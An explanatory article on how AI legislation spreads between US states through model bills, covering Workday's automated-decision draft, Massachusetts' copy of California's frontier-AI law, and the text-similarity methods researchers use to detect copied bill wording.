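# How AI legislation spreads between US states and abroad through model bills

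## What a model bill is and why legislatures copy

Most American law on artificial intelligence comes from state legislatures. Congress has passed no general AI statute, and in 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. State legislators usually take wording from other states, companies, campaign groups and associations of legislators, then change it to suit local law and politics. Political scientists study this as part of policy diffusion, the process by which one government's adoption of a policy makes others more or less likely to adopt it.

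A model bill is a template written for legislators in several jurisdictions to introduce as their own bill. Its author need not hold office. Copying another state's enacted law is different, because that text has already gone through hearings, amendments and votes and has a public record. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) note in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* that Massachusetts Senate bill 2630, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), reproduces the text of California's enacted law on frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems. The bill replaces California's Office of Emergency Services with the Massachusetts attorney general and renames a planned public computing cluster from "CalCompute" to "MassCompute".

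States vary in how much they copy. In a health bill from the same Massachusetts committee, the limits on insurers' use of AI follow a California law and the limits on AI in therapy follow an Illinois one, according to Senator Michael Moore's *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025). Illinois passed a frontier-model law in 2026 that follows those of California and New York but also requires outside audits from 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Connecticut took only the protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

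An enacted law can also serve as a model. Once one state passes a model bill, later states can copy the statute without knowing who first wrote it. The origins of California's frontier AI law are known. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he convened a group of experts, and a California State Assembly analysis describes the 2025 bill as an attempt to carry out their recommendations. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

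### From draft to law

Anyone can draft a bill, but generally only a member of the legislature can introduce it, so an outside author must first find a sponsor. Workday, which sells human-resources software, shared a confidential draft with legislators. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* found closely similar language in bills from six states in early 2024. The legislature's own lawyers usually put a sponsor's text into the state's legal format before it goes further.

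The bill then goes to a committee, which holds hearings and may amend the bill, replace its text or let it die. Lobbyists and advocates propose wording to the committee as well as to the sponsor. The California text entered Massachusetts when a committee received an earlier bill from Senator Barry Finegold and reported out S. 2630 in its place.

A bill that survives committee reaches the floor, where the whole chamber votes on amendments and then on the bill. A second chamber then repeats the process, except in Nebraska, which has only one. If the two chambers pass different versions, a conference committee with members from both negotiates a single text.

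Legislators can add new wording even this late. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate attached frontier-AI provisions to an economic development bill. Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill* lists an amendment on risk reports and independent verification among those the Senate adopted. Wording close to California's also appeared in the House, in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, but the version the House passed contains no frontier-AI provisions. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the bill has been in conference since 30 July and dies if the chambers cannot agree by 5 January 2027.

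The governor acts last and can sign the bill, veto it, or bargain over its wording. New York's legislature passed a frontier-AI bill, the RAISE Act, that differed from California's law. The governor signed it on condition that a later amendment would make it nearly identical to California's, as Botero and Zweifel-Keegan recount.

A state's legislative calendar limits how long a bill can stay pending. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker from the government-relations firm MultiState, lists 44 states that entered the second year of a two-year session in 2026. Unfinished bills carry over from the first year in 23 of them, while in the other 21 a sponsor who wants to try again has to reintroduce the bill. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years.

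### Four mechanisms of diffusion

Political scientists commonly distinguish four reasons why a policy moves from one government to another.

- Learning: legislators look at how a policy worked elsewhere and adopt or avoid it accordingly. Broad bills against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared in 2026, the year Colorado cut back its own pioneering law, which fits legislators taking Colorado as a warning.
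- Competition: a state acts so as not to lose business to its neighbours. Texas followed Utah in creating a "regulatory sandbox", where companies can test AI products under lighter rules.
- Imitation: a state adopts a policy because a prominent state has it, whatever the results. The Massachusetts committee's version of California's frontier law has a filing date nine days after Newsom signed the original, too soon for anyone to know how the law worked.
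- Coercion: a higher government uses force or money. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws.

Real cases seldom fit just one of these mechanisms, and their effects are hard to measure. Coercion is the mechanism with at least some data. Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 39 by the same date a year earlier. The federal threat could explain the drop. If money were driving it, the states that held back should have more broadband funding at stake. They have an average of $920.9 million, against $742.2 million for the states that legislated. But the first group includes California, which was still in session. Counting it among the states with AI laws narrows the gap, to $873.7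 million against $779.6 million. Brennen sees no simple pattern by funding or by party.

### Why small legislatures borrow, and from whom

In many states, legislators work part-time. They meet for a few months, earn their living elsewhere and share a small staff that covers every subject. A bill on automated decision systems (software whose scores, rankings or recommendations make or guide decisions about people) needs workable definitions and exemptions, and it must fit existing civil-rights law. Starting from a ready text saves most of the work of drafting one. If another state has already enacted the text, the sponsor can also cite that to reassure doubtful colleagues. The text's author often supplies expertise as well. The Record reports that a Workday lobbyist made this point to Washington state legislators, saying that the company thinks about AI far more than most people who seek office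 do.

Legislatures with few staff should therefore borrow more, which researchers can test with text-reuse studies that look for wording two bills share. Thin staffing cannot be the whole explanation, because Massachusetts has a full-time legislature and still copied California. Clyde Shavers, a Washington state representative who worked with Workday and other technology companies on a bill, told The Record that conflicting state rules would be hard for companies to follow, which is another motive for copying.

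Companies that offer text generally want rules that they can already meet and that are the same everywhere. Workday's draft covered only tools that were the "controlling factor" in a consequential decision, such as one about jobs, housing or credit. It relied on impact assessments, which are written reviews of risk that a company can carry out itself, while critics wanted audits by outsiders. But companies don't all take the same position. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois frontier bill, including its audits. According to Engine, OpenAI spoke of "reverse federalism", in which firms across the country end up following a rule once a few big states agree on it. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI over the Massachusetts Senate's proposal for independent evaluations every four months.

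Trade associations speak for many firms at once, and they tend to ask for narrow duties and limited liability. The Computer & Communications Industry Association is typical. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) calls for "targeted, practical safeguards" and one consistent national approach, and warns against broad definitions and expansive liability. For much of the industry, a national approach means preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

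Unions want terms that protect people at work, such as advance notice, limits on monitoring and a human decision-maker. Massachusetts bill S. 35 shows how such terms can be written into law, whoever drafted it. It would require employers to get written consent before monitoring workers electronically and to give 30 days' notice before using the resulting data to hire, promote or discipline. Employers could not rely mainly on that data for such decisions. A New York law on state agencies addresses unions' own role more directly by barring AI systems from affecting rights under an existing collective bargaining agreement.

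Advocacy groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology press for independent audits, notice to the people affected and a right to sue. They criticize company drafts largely for what those drafts leave out.

Legislators' associations serve their members, who want bill text they can use and some assurance that colleagues elsewhere are taking a similar approach. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) has a working group to coordinate approaches to AI, while the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) publishes model bills. Connecticut state senator James Maroney has convened a separate multistate group of legislators.

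### The precedent of privacy law

Privacy legislation favoured by industry had already spread widely between states. Virginia passed a general consumer-privacy law in 2021, and Connecticut passed a similar one in 2022. Both let people see, correct and delete the data that companies hold about them and refuse some uses of it, and only the attorney general can enforce them. The Record reports that Amazon helped write privacy legislation that became a model for several states. Connecticut's law, which Maroney sponsored, then became the dominant version. Many states copied it with help from the working group that Maroney later turned towards AI.

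Congress left states room to legislate throughout this period. As late as September 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) reported that experts expected no federal privacy law that year. Without a federal law, the first text that companies will tolerate and a legislature will pass has a large advantage, because every later sponsor can point to it.

Many of the privacy laws also affect AI directly because they include a right to opt out of, or to question, automated decisions with legal effects. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this right a staple of new privacy bills. Connecticut went further in 2025 by amending its privacy law to require impact assessments for automated decisions and let consumers review them (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025, *The State of State AI*). Some states that copied a privacy law therefore also copied an AI rule, perhaps without thinking of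 it as one.

### Who may enforce the law

Drafters can choose among three main ways to enforce a bill, or combine them. The first is through the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, who investigates and sues on the public's behalf. Massachusetts S. 2630 relies only on the attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The second is through an agency, which can often also write detailed rules under the law. California's privacy agency, for example, drafted requirements for notice, risk assessments and opt-outs in automated decisions. The third is a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under the law themselves.

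Lobbyists fight hard over who can enforce a bill because that determines how much effect the rest of it has. An attorney general has a fixed budget and many other laws to enforce. Critics of the Workday-style bills told The Record that such offices lack the capacity, and often the expertise, to police AI in every workplace. A private right of action, which lets individuals sue, needs no public budget, and it makes a company's legal exposure grow with the number of people its system affects. Companies see a risk of costly suits over technical breaches. Advocates answer that a right only an official can assert may never be used. Cody Venzke of the ACLU pointed out that people who suffer discrimination at work expect to be able to sue. A sponsor who copies a statute that only the attorney general can enforce also copies that restriction, unless someone reopens the issue.

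### How many bills, and how many become law

Published counts of state AI bills for the same year differ by a factor of more than five, mostly because the trackers define an AI bill differently. MultiState counts almost anything related to AI, including study committees, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition. The Cato Institute cites NCSL figures for AI-focused measures. Gluck and colleagues, at the Future of Privacy Forum, count only bills that could affect private companies. They call a bill "enacted" once both chambers have passed it, so nine of their 20 enacted bills still awaited a governor's signature. Brennen counts only laws, and counts those on data centres separately.

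| Source | Period | Introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 2024 | 635 | 99 | 16% |
| MultiState | 2025 | 1,208 | 145 | 12% |
| NCSL, in Cato Institute | 2025 | over 1,000 | about 100 | about 10% |
| Gluck and colleagues | 2025, to September | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |
| Brennen | 2025 | no count | 159 | – |
| Brennen | 2026, to 1 July | no count | 109 | – |

States enacted AI laws slightly more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, when they had enacted 121 by the same date. The share of bills enacted can be misleading because legislators in New York and several other states introduce twin bills, one in each chamber, to pass a single law. MultiState counts New York's twins as two bills when they are introduced but as one when they are enacted, which lowers the share.

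A large number of AI laws can create few new duties for companies. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) found that only 26 (19%) of the 136 laws on its list that November required anything specific of private developers, who build AI systems, or deployers, who use them in their business. Nearly half of the 136 dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic or altered media that show people saying or doing things they did not. Most of those laws regulate the person who makes or spreads the fake.

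## How copied bill text is detected and counted

A reader can find reused text by comparing two bills side by side, but doing this for a whole year's legislation takes too long. The 1,208 AI bills in MultiState's 2025 count form more than 700,000 pairs. Researchers therefore use software that scores the similarity of each pair. The most important scores for the studies below are cosine similarity, which compares word counts across whole bills, and the fuzzy ratio, which compares sentences character by character.

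### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity starts from a list of how often each word occurs in a text. Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, applied it to state laws. They first removed numbers, punctuation, preambles and common words such as "the" and "of". If Aᵢ is the number of times that word i occurs in one text and Bᵢ the number of times it occurs in the other, then:

cosine similarity = Σ(Aᵢ × Bᵢ) / (√ΣAᵢ² × √ΣBᵢ²)

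The numerator multiplies each word's counts in the two texts and adds up the products, so only words that occur in both texts contribute. The denominator corrects for length, since a long bill would otherwise score highly just by having more words. The score runs from 0, when the texts share no words, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions.

Take two invented sentences. Sentence A is "The deployer shall complete an impact assessment and publish the assessment." Sentence B is "The deployer shall complete an assessment." Without "the", "an" and "and", the counts are:

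| Word | Count in A | Count in B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| deployer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| shall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| impact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| assessment | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| publish | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 5. The squared counts add up to 9 for A and 4 for B, so the score is 5 / (√9 × √4), or 0.83. Word order has no effect, so the nonsensical "An assessment shall complete the deployer" also scores 0.83 against sentence A.

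Two bills on the same subject will share many words even if nobody copied anything. Hansen and colleagues compared each state's law with the most similar earlier law on the same subject and found a median similarity score of 0.65. Some of that similarity comes from the shared subject alone, so they use the scores to rank pairs of laws and don't set a threshold for proving copying.

### The fuzzy ratio

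Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, used a fuzzy ratio to search AI bills for copied sentences. It depends on how many single characters one would have to insert or delete to turn one sentence into the other. The formula in RapidFuzz, the software library they used, is:

fuzzy ratio = 1 − (insertions + deletions) / (combined length)

Replacing a character counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion. If two 60-character sentences differ in eight characters, there are 16 edits over a combined length of 120 characters, so the score is 1 − 16/120, or 0.87.

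A small edit can change what a law requires. Changing "shall" to "may" in a 60-character sentence turns a duty into an option, but it takes only six single-character edits and leaves a similarity score of 0.95.

Pham and colleagues used a variant called the partial ratio, which finds the stretch of the longer sentence that best matches the shorter one and scores only that stretch. In RapidFuzz's examples, "this is a test" and "this is a test!" score about 97% on the ordinary ratio and 100% on the partial one. This helps with legislation because drafters often add words to a sentence they have copied. But the added words can matter a lot. A bill might copy a duty word for word and then exempt every company with fewer than fifty employees, and the sentence would still score 100% or just below.

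### The ACLU and Brown University study

The ACLU and Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility released the study by Pham and colleagues in January 2026. It covers bills introduced from January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, to mid-April 2025. The texts came from Open States, a public database of state and federal legislation.

The researchers searched for about fifty terms, including "facial recognition", "deep fake" and "language model". They left out the abbreviation "AI", partly because "ai" is also a word in Hawaiian. A single mention of "artificial intelligence" or "automated decision" was enough to include a bill. Other bills needed at least four keyword matches, or a high number of matches for their length. This excluded bills such as an Arizona pornography bill that mentions facial recognition once. They also excluded about 89 budget bills, and Puerto Rico's bills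 because most are in Spanish.

That left 1,804 bills, with 1,564 in the states and Washington, D.C., and 240 in Congress. New York had the most with 176, followed by Massachusetts with 119 and California with 112. About 30% of the bills dealt with setting up task forces.

Two steps in preparing the bills could hide copying. The authors used only the latest version of each bill, so they could not detect copied wording that a committee had removed. They also shortened the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words to the opening and the passages around keywords, which left 23% of the words on average. Copied sentences in the rest of those bills would have been lost.

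The study then looked for sentences from three model texts: Workday's draft on automated decision tools; the Online Civil Rights Act, written by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a civil-rights group; and ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act. It split every text into sentences and ignored those shorter than ten words. It called a bill "highly similar" to a model text if at least ten of the model's sentences had a partial ratio of 80% or more with wording in the bill.

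| Model text | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Congress 5, Illinois 2, Massachusetts 2, New York 2, Washington 1 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | Illinois 3, California 2, New York 1, Oklahoma 1, Rhode Island 1, Washington 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Indiana 1, North Carolina 1, Texas 1, Utah 1 |

The 25 matches are 1.4% of the sample, or slightly less if any bill matches two of the three texts. This figure doesn't estimate how much AI legislation is copied overall, because the search covered only those three texts. The count would leave out a bill that copies another state's statute, as Massachusetts later did with California's frontier law.

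The Record's list of six bills resembling Workday's draft, each from a different state, offers a check on the method. Pham and colleagues matched all of them except Connecticut's Senate bill 2, which fell short of their threshold. They also matched Oklahoma's House bill 3835, which The Record had not reported. The five listed bills and Oklahoma's make up six of the nine Workday matches, so three others must have met the threshold too. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a shorter article, is less exact because it describes the Oklahoma bill as an addition to The Record's six without excluding Connecticut's.

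Workday matches fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. The paper suggests that press coverage and campaigning against the draft may have contributed. That is plausible, but the comparison is between a full year and three and a half months, and with numbers this small, a few sponsors could account for the change. Sponsors who didn't want to be associated with the draft could also have reworded the text.

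The ten-sentence threshold also affects the counts, since it excludes a bill that copies nine important sentences and includes one that copies ten routine ones. The same threshold applies to all three texts, but it may be easier to meet for the Lawyers' Committee's, which is longer. Ten sentences are a smaller share of a long text, and a long text has more sentences that could match by chance. The threshold was meant to be stricter for that text. With totals of 12, 9 and 4, a few borderline bills could change which text appears most influential.

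### Copying in other areas of state law

Older research covers subjects on which many more states have legislated. In 2019 reporters at USA Today and the Arizona Republic compared nearly a million bills from all 50 states and Congress with known model bills. They found at least 10,000 from the previous eight years that were almost entirely copied, and more than 2,100 of these had become law. The copies made up about 1% of all the bills. The ACLU and Brown study found a similar share, 1.4%, but the two figures are hard to compare because "almost entirely copied" is a much stricter test than ten matching sentences. Neither search could find copies of a model text that its author had kept private.

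Hansen and colleagues asked whether legislatures with fewer resources copy more. They gathered the texts of nearly 400 laws on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, such as "safe haven" laws, which let parents hand over a newborn without prosecution. For each law, they calculated the cosine similarity with every earlier state's law on the same subject and kept the highest score. They compared these scores with an index of legislative professionalism, which combines staff, time in session and pay.

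Less professional legislatures copied more. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model predicts that a law passed by California's legislature, the most professional, would score 20.7 points lower than one passed by New Hampshire's, the least. This estimate adjusts for differences in how likely states are to adopt a policy. A second index of professionalism gives a gap of about 14 points. States also copied more as time passed and as more states adopted the policy.

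Staff seem to matter most, as one would expect if legislators borrow text to save drafting work. When staff spending, session length and pay were tested together, only staff spending had a clear effect. Each extra $100,000 per legislator was associated with a drop of 3.9 points. But that result lost its statistical significance in a model with weaker assumptions about the data, and the paper calls it suggestive. The evidence is stronger for professionalism as a whole than for staff in particular.

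A model bill raised the scores by about nine points. Professional legislatures copied less whether or not a model bill existed. Some of the six policies classed as having no model bill may have had one, because some groups keep their texts private. All 12 policies in the study spread widely, so the results may not hold for bills that failed everywhere.

Keeping only the highest score can also understate copying from several places, because a law that combines provisions from several sources is less similar to each of them than a plain copy would be. Indiana's religious-freedom law, for example, combined provisions that had already passed in South Carolina and Texas. The combination gave businesses room to discriminate against gay and transgender customers, which the legislature soon had to correct.

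Other studies have used similarity scores to map where each state got its text. Jansa and Garrett (2015), in *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, linked each state's law to the state or interest group whose text it most resembled. They studied limits on insurance coverage for abortion and "stand your ground" laws, which widen the right to use force in self-defence. An interest group was at the centre of each network, Americans United for Life for the abortion laws and ALEC for the self-defence laws.

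LaCombe, Audero and Spicka (2025), in *Model Legislation and the Diffusion of LGBTQ Policies*, found extensive borrowing on both sides of a polarised subject, in bans on gender-affirming care and in bans on conversion therapy, which aims to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. For both policies, states borrowed from interest groups and from each other. When they borrowed from each other, it was mostly from states with similar party control, ideology and legislative professionalism. Interest groups were more central to the spread of the bans on gender-affirming care.

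### Which states act on AI, and where their wording comes from

Researchers can also study diffusion by tracking only which states adopted a policy and when, without comparing bill text. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues did this in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* for 2018 to 2022, when state legislators introduced 181 AI bills and enacted 27. States were less likely to pass AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues think legislators feared that voters worried about the economy would see AI as a threat to jobs. States under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to act, but this result was only weakly significant.

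The study found no significant effect from earlier adoption by a bordering state or an ideologically similar one. This is weak evidence against diffusion, because the analysis covered only 27 laws and treated them all alike, from study committees to limits on insurers' algorithms. A state that copied one bill from its neighbour would hardly affect the result. The finding on inflation is also less solid than it looks, because the study used the national rate, which gave it only a handful of yearly values.

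School guidance shows more directly where wording on AI comes from. State education departments publish this non-binding guidance to help schools decide how to use AI. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compares each document from 35 states and Puerto Rico with model guidance from TeachAI, an initiative that the computing-education nonprofit Code.org helped launch.

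One study found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 nearly identical sentences. The phrases overlap, so copying a single 30-word passage produces 21 of them, and the number of borrowed passages is much smaller than the phrase count. Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, while Utah and West Virginia adapted it. Of the 36 documents, 28 cite TeachAI.

Here too, states in the same region were no more likely to cite the same sources than states far apart. Much of what they had in common came from federal law and a few national organisations. The study suggests that looking only at neighbours might miss diffusion, although an education department can probably reuse a template more easily than a legislature can, because it needs no votes in two chambers.

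### Who copied whom

A similarity score doesn't show which text was copied from the other. Dates can help, but they aren't always enough. Three bills from 2023 match Workday's draft, which became public only when The Record published it in March 2024. Pham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether Workday had already shared the draft with the bills' sponsors or had drawn on the bills to write it.

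The Lawyers' Committee text raises the same problem. The group released it in December 2023, yet four bills from that year match it. The group may have shared earlier drafts or borrowed from the bills. Legislators could also have added the wording after the release, since the study used each bill's latest version.

The origin of the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 is much clearer, because its sponsor openly built it on the Lawyers' Committee text. Pham and colleagues compared the two sentence by sentence and found matches in almost the same order throughout. The Act left out only the model's title on data security. The ACLU, which co-produced the study, had endorsed the Act.

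A state can also copy a law indirectly, through a model bill or another state's version. Florida adopted its stand-your-ground law in 2005, ALEC produced a similar model bill that year, and Oklahoma passed its version in 2011. Oklahoma's law has a similarity score of 0.88 with Florida's, according to Hansen and colleagues, and 0.948 with ALEC's model, according to Jansa and Garrett. If the two studies prepared their texts in the same way, Oklahoma probably worked from ALEC's version, but it could have copied another state that had used ALEC's version first.

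A shared mistake is better evidence of copying than a high similarity score, because two drafters are unlikely to make the same error independently. Hansen and colleagues describe a Missouri bill that Governor Jay Nixon vetoed because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model bill.

An explicit credit is even better evidence of copying. Memon and colleagues found 61 cases in which one state's school guidance cited another state. In eight of them, the state acknowledged taking something specific, as when Wisconsin described material as "borrowed from" Washington. Bills seldom contain such credits, so to establish who wrote a bill's text, researchers usually need outside evidence, such as a leaked draft, emails or an interview with the sponsor.

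### Reworded bills and standard clauses

All these measures can miss a reworded bill. Legislatures' lawyers routinely reword outside drafts to fit the state's own style. A bill can keep a model bill's duties, exemptions and means of enforcement while few of its sentences reach 80% similarity.

Sentence embeddings are one possible way to detect reworded text. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Software can then compare the lists using the same cosine formula used for word counts. Memon and colleagues used embeddings for school guidance, but they counted only sentences that scored at least 0.98, which leaves little room for paraphrase. A lower threshold would catch more rewording, but also sentences that different people wrote independently about the same thing.

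*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) uses embeddings to compare 91 policy documents with descriptions of particular policy aims. This helps find documents with the same aim, but copying is still hard to tell from agreement, because two legislatures can share an aim without either having read the other's bill.

Standard legal wording can produce false matches by making unrelated bills look alike. Many bills end with stock clauses on when the law takes effect, or on what happens if a court strikes down part of it. Two sponsors may also take the same definition from a federal statute. Removing preambles, as Hansen and colleagues did, deals with part of the problem. Requiring ten matching sentences also helps, although a long bill can contain many stock sentences. Researchers could also give less weight to any sentence that appears in many unrelated bills.

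The scores also treat every word or character alike, whatever its legal importance. Oklahoma's self-defence law is 88% similar to Florida's, but it extends protection to people who use deadly force at work. In a bill on automated decisions, the definition of a covered tool matters more than most of the rest of the text. Replacing "controlling factor" with "factor" in Workday's draft would bring many more hiring tools under the law but barely change the score.

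## Workday's draft and the bills on automated decision tools

More than half of the Fortune 500 use Workday's software. Nearly one in four US job applications passes through its platform, according to *Workday's Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level* (Laufer, 2024), slides the company showed to state legislators. State rules on hiring software would therefore apply to some of Workday's main products. Its model bill dealt with "automated decision tools", the term many 2023 and 2024 bills used for automated decision systems.

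### Six bills in early 2024

The six state bills that The Record linked to Workday's confidential draft all appeared within six weeks of each other.

| State | Date of introduction, 2024 | Workday's known part |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 8 January | Sponsor did not comment |
| Washington | 8 January | Sponsor worked with Workday and other technology companies |
| Connecticut | 7 February | Sponsor considered the draft after Workday executives sent it |
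| Rhode Island | 7 February | Workday denied lobbying on AI there |
| Illinois | 8 February | Workday denied lobbying on AI there |
| California | 15 February | Workday publicly said it had contributed |

None of the six bills became law. Workday's role was most open in California, where Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced her bill with a press release in which Chandler Morse, a senior Workday lobbyist, said the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development". A Microsoft executive also offered support. In Connecticut, Senator James Maroney confirmed that Workday had sent him the draft, and key passages of his bill at the time matched it almost word for word.

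Workday's denials for Rhode Island and Illinois don't rule out copying, because sponsors there could have taken the wording from another state's bill. They probably didn't get it from Workday's presentation to Maroney's multistate group of legislators on 1 March, because all six bills had appeared by then. Lobbying didn't always lead to a bill. In October 2023 Morse told Maryland legislators that Workday was holding "active" discussions in at least five state capitals and urged them to settle on a model that other states could share. Nobody had introduced a bill in Maryland by the time The Record published its investigation.

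The draft's best-known phrase, "controlling factor", may not have been Workday's own. According to *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), California's 2023 bill AB 331 was the first in that state to use it. That June, Workday's *Towards Trusted Innovation* (2023) praised AB 331 as "a promising benchmark" because it used this test. Workday could have taken the phrase from the bill, or suggested it to the drafters before the bill was introduced.

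### The draft's main provisions

The draft covered a tool only if someone had specifically developed and marketed it, or specifically modified it, "to be the controlling factor in making a consequential decision". Read literally, this test depends on what the tool was built or sold to do, not on how much a particular employer relies on it.

The draft required impact assessments for tools within that scope. Workday's 2023 paper argued that many companies already knew how to do these, because European data-protection law and several state privacy laws require them. It called mandatory outside audits "premature", because auditors had no agreed technical standards for testing AI tools and no binding professional standards of their own. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) objected that an auditor is at least supposed to be impartial, while a company that assesses its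 own product has a conflict of interest. Both points have some force, since an audit without agreed criteria can be worthless, as can an assessment that nobody outside the company checks.

Workday also wanted separate duties for developers and deployers. In Laufer's slides, both have to assess and manage risks, but developers give information to deployers, and deployers notify the people affected. According to the slides, developers "don't make consequential decisions". This division suits a company that sells tools to employers, since the employer has to deal with the applicant. It is also practical because a vendor often can't see how a customer has set up the software or what data the customer feeds into it.

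The draft gave workers no private right of action. When asked how the public could hold companies accountable without outside audits, Workday pointed out that the California bill gave oversight to the attorney general and the state's Civil Rights Department.

### A hiring tool that ranks 500 applicants

Suppose 500 people apply for one job. Software scores and ranks the applications. A recruiter reads the top 25, interviews five people and hires one.

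Under the "controlling factor" test, the employer can argue that the recruiter made the decision. The vendor can add that it sold the software as an aid to recruiters, which matters because the test depends on how the tool was developed, marketed or modified. A rejected applicant could reply that nobody opened the other 475 applications, so the ranking was the only factor for those people. AB 331 did not define "controlling factor", so a court would have had to choose between these readings. The employer and vendor would probably win if the marketing consistently described the tool as an aid. The law would then not apply, and the employer would not have to notify the applicants or do an impact assessment.

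California already uses a broader definition of automated decision systems for its inventory of high-risk systems in state agencies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) sets out this definition, which covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation "used to assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking" and that materially affects people. A law for private employers that used this definition would cover the ranking tool, because the tool's scores help the recruiter choose and the choice affects who gets the job. The recruiter's final say would not exempt the tool, because the definition includes software that only assists a person's decision.

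The "substantial factor" test, which Connecticut's bill introduced and Colorado adopted, falls between these two. Colorado's version applied when AI output helped make a consequential decision and could alter the outcome. The ranking meets that test too, because if the software moved an applicant from 300th place to 10th, the recruiter would read an application that would otherwise have gone unopened.

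Broad tests can cover software that few people would call AI, a problem Rice and colleagues describe from the industry's side. California's privacy agency at first proposed to cover technology that "facilitates" human decisions, and companies objected that this could include calculators, spreadsheets and scheduling software. For example, a recruiter who sorts applicants by years of experience in a spreadsheet is using software to facilitate a decision. Drafters can partly answer this objection by listing exceptions, as California's inventory law does for calculators, databases and spam filters, but they still have to decide whether to cover ordinary software that does simple scoring.

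### Can employers exempt themselves?

Critics objected most to the combination of the "controlling factor" test and self-assessment. An employer decides for itself whether its tool is a controlling factor, and if it decides the tool isn't, it has no duty to assess the tool or tell workers about it. Workers who don't know about the tool can't challenge that decision, and no outside auditor examines it. Scherer called the result "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation made the same point about notice, and added that the lack of audits makes an employer's claim to be exempt much harder to contest.

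Workday replied that a tool poses less risk when an informed person uses its output but remains responsible for the decision. In its 2023 paper, the company argued that a tool that replaces human decisions can make them faster, in greater numbers and without a person's judgment. Workday thinks the law should reflect this difference in risk, and cited New York City's hiring law as taking a similar approach.

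The draft's test did not distinguish between a recruiter who reads all 500 applications, using the ranking as a second opinion, and one who reads only the top 25. The first can catch the software's mistakes. The second can correct errors among those 25, but will never see a strong candidate whom the software wrongly placed 400th. Workday's reasons for treating automated tools as riskier, speed and volume, apply to the software's first cut even though a human makes the final choice.

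A 2025 ResumeBuilder survey gives a rough idea of how much use the test might leave out. In 2026, a coalition of unions and advocacy groups cited the survey in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. In the survey, 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, such as raises and layoffs. This included 12% of all managers who let AI make final decisions without human input. The other 48% of managers kept some human involvement, so many of their tools could fall outside a "controlling factor" law. The survey is weak evidence, since it comes from a careers website and depends on managers' own accounts.

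People can still sue under older discrimination laws. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, alleges in a class action that Workday's software helped reject him for more than 100 jobs and is more likely to reject applicants who are Black, disabled or over 40. Workday told The Record that the suit was without merit. Applicants who don't know an employer used such a tool will find it hard to bring a case like Mobley's.

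### California's general bills

California legislators have considered a general bill on automated decisions every year since 2023, but none has passed. In the same period they approved several narrower bills on AI at work, including SB 7, which the governor vetoed, and its successor SB 947, which he signed.

| Bill | Years | Scope | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 331 | 2023 | Consequential decisions in many fields | Did not pass |
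| AB 2930 | 2024 | Consequential decisions in many fields | Did not pass |
| AB 1018 | 2025–26 | Consequential decisions in many fields | Passed the Assembly, died in the Senate |
| SB 7 | 2025 | Employment, including hiring | Vetoed |
| SB 947 | 2026 | Employment, mainly discipline and dismissal | Signed |

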